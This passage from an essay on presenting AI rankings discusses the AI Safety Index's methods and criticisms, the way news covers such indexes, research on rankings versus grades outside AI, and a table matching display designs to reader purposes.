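The bottom four companies in the table are the four that didn't answer the survey. Answering it is one of the indicators, and the survey supplied evidence for others, so some of the difference in scores may reflect openness. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to talk about it. The institute says it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies report. The Index also partly measures agreement with its publisher, because one indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October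 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe.

Another objection is that an average can hide weaknesses. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's first place with the panel's criticism of its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. The Index gave Anthropic only a C+ and doesn't claim that the company is safe, but good marks for transparency can offset bad ones for conduct, and a reader who sees only "first" will not notice. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs, so they are of limited use for choosing one.

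When the first edition appeared in 2024, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said of the grades, "The purpose of this is not to shame anybody." It is hard to tell whether they have improved anything. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but the institute also added two indicators and one panel member. The institute kept the other 35 indicators, so the comparison is fairer than most between versions of an index, though not exact.

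The format seems to affect news coverage. eWeek led with the fact that no company scored above a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with weakened commitments, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) covered the previous edition the same way. Headlines about capability rankings usually name the winner. Three headlines are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that grades draw attention to how well companies did, while ranks draw attention to their order.

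### When more detail helps less

Each extra column can give another company something to advertise. Suppose eight companies have equally good models and luck decides each column separately. With one column, one company can claim first place. On average, between two and three companies can claim it with three columns, and between five and six can with nine. The claims would all be true, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from them.

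Readers may also ignore the detail. Most of the researchers Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed already preferred advice from people they trusted, and a page with 17 tables is unlikely to change that. Someone who gives up on the tables will probably choose a familiar brand, which could easily be worse than following a flawed ranking.

Research outside AI suggests that the format of a comparison can matter as much as its content. *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) examines the college rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. When the magazine printed explicit ranks, a college that rose one place received about 1% more applications. When it listed colleges alphabetically, the underlying ranks had no effect on applications, even though readers had the data and method to work them out. So people respond to a printed order but may not work one out themselves. Printing the order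 is useful if it is informative, but a difference of one place in a college ranking is rarely informative.

Showing less information can help even without a ranking. Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2007) found in *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* that people in experiments on choosing a hospital understood more and chose better when the display was simpler and drew attention to the most important measures. The benefit was largest for people who were less comfortable with numbers.

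Grades can change behaviour too. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that restaurants in Los Angeles got better inspection scores after they had to post hygiene grades, and that customers became more responsive to hygiene.

None of these studies involved AI, and a company spending millions on a model can afford to read more carefully than a patient or a diner. They do suggest that a publisher should put a simple answer to one question at the top of the page and keep the detail a click away. The right simple answer depends on the reader's purpose:

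| Purpose | Design that fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cut hundreds of models down to a few to test | Ranking with rank intervals | Versions of one model fill the shortlist |
| Offer a few models to people with different tastes | Varied portfolio | Readers mistake its order for an order of quality |
| Get the most from a fixed budget | Plot of score against cost | Steps smaller than the noise, and unreliable costs |
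| Choose for a known mix of work | Weights set by the reader | People adjust the weights until a favourite wins |
| Choose for one kind of work | Separate table for that work | Too few tasks or votes |
| Decide whether a system is acceptable at all | Grade against a fixed standard | Errors by the judges, and a standard that moves |
| Press companies to change their practices | Report card from experts | Credit for openness instead of safety |
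| Check a close or surprising result | Record attached to the row | A precise account of an irrelevant test |
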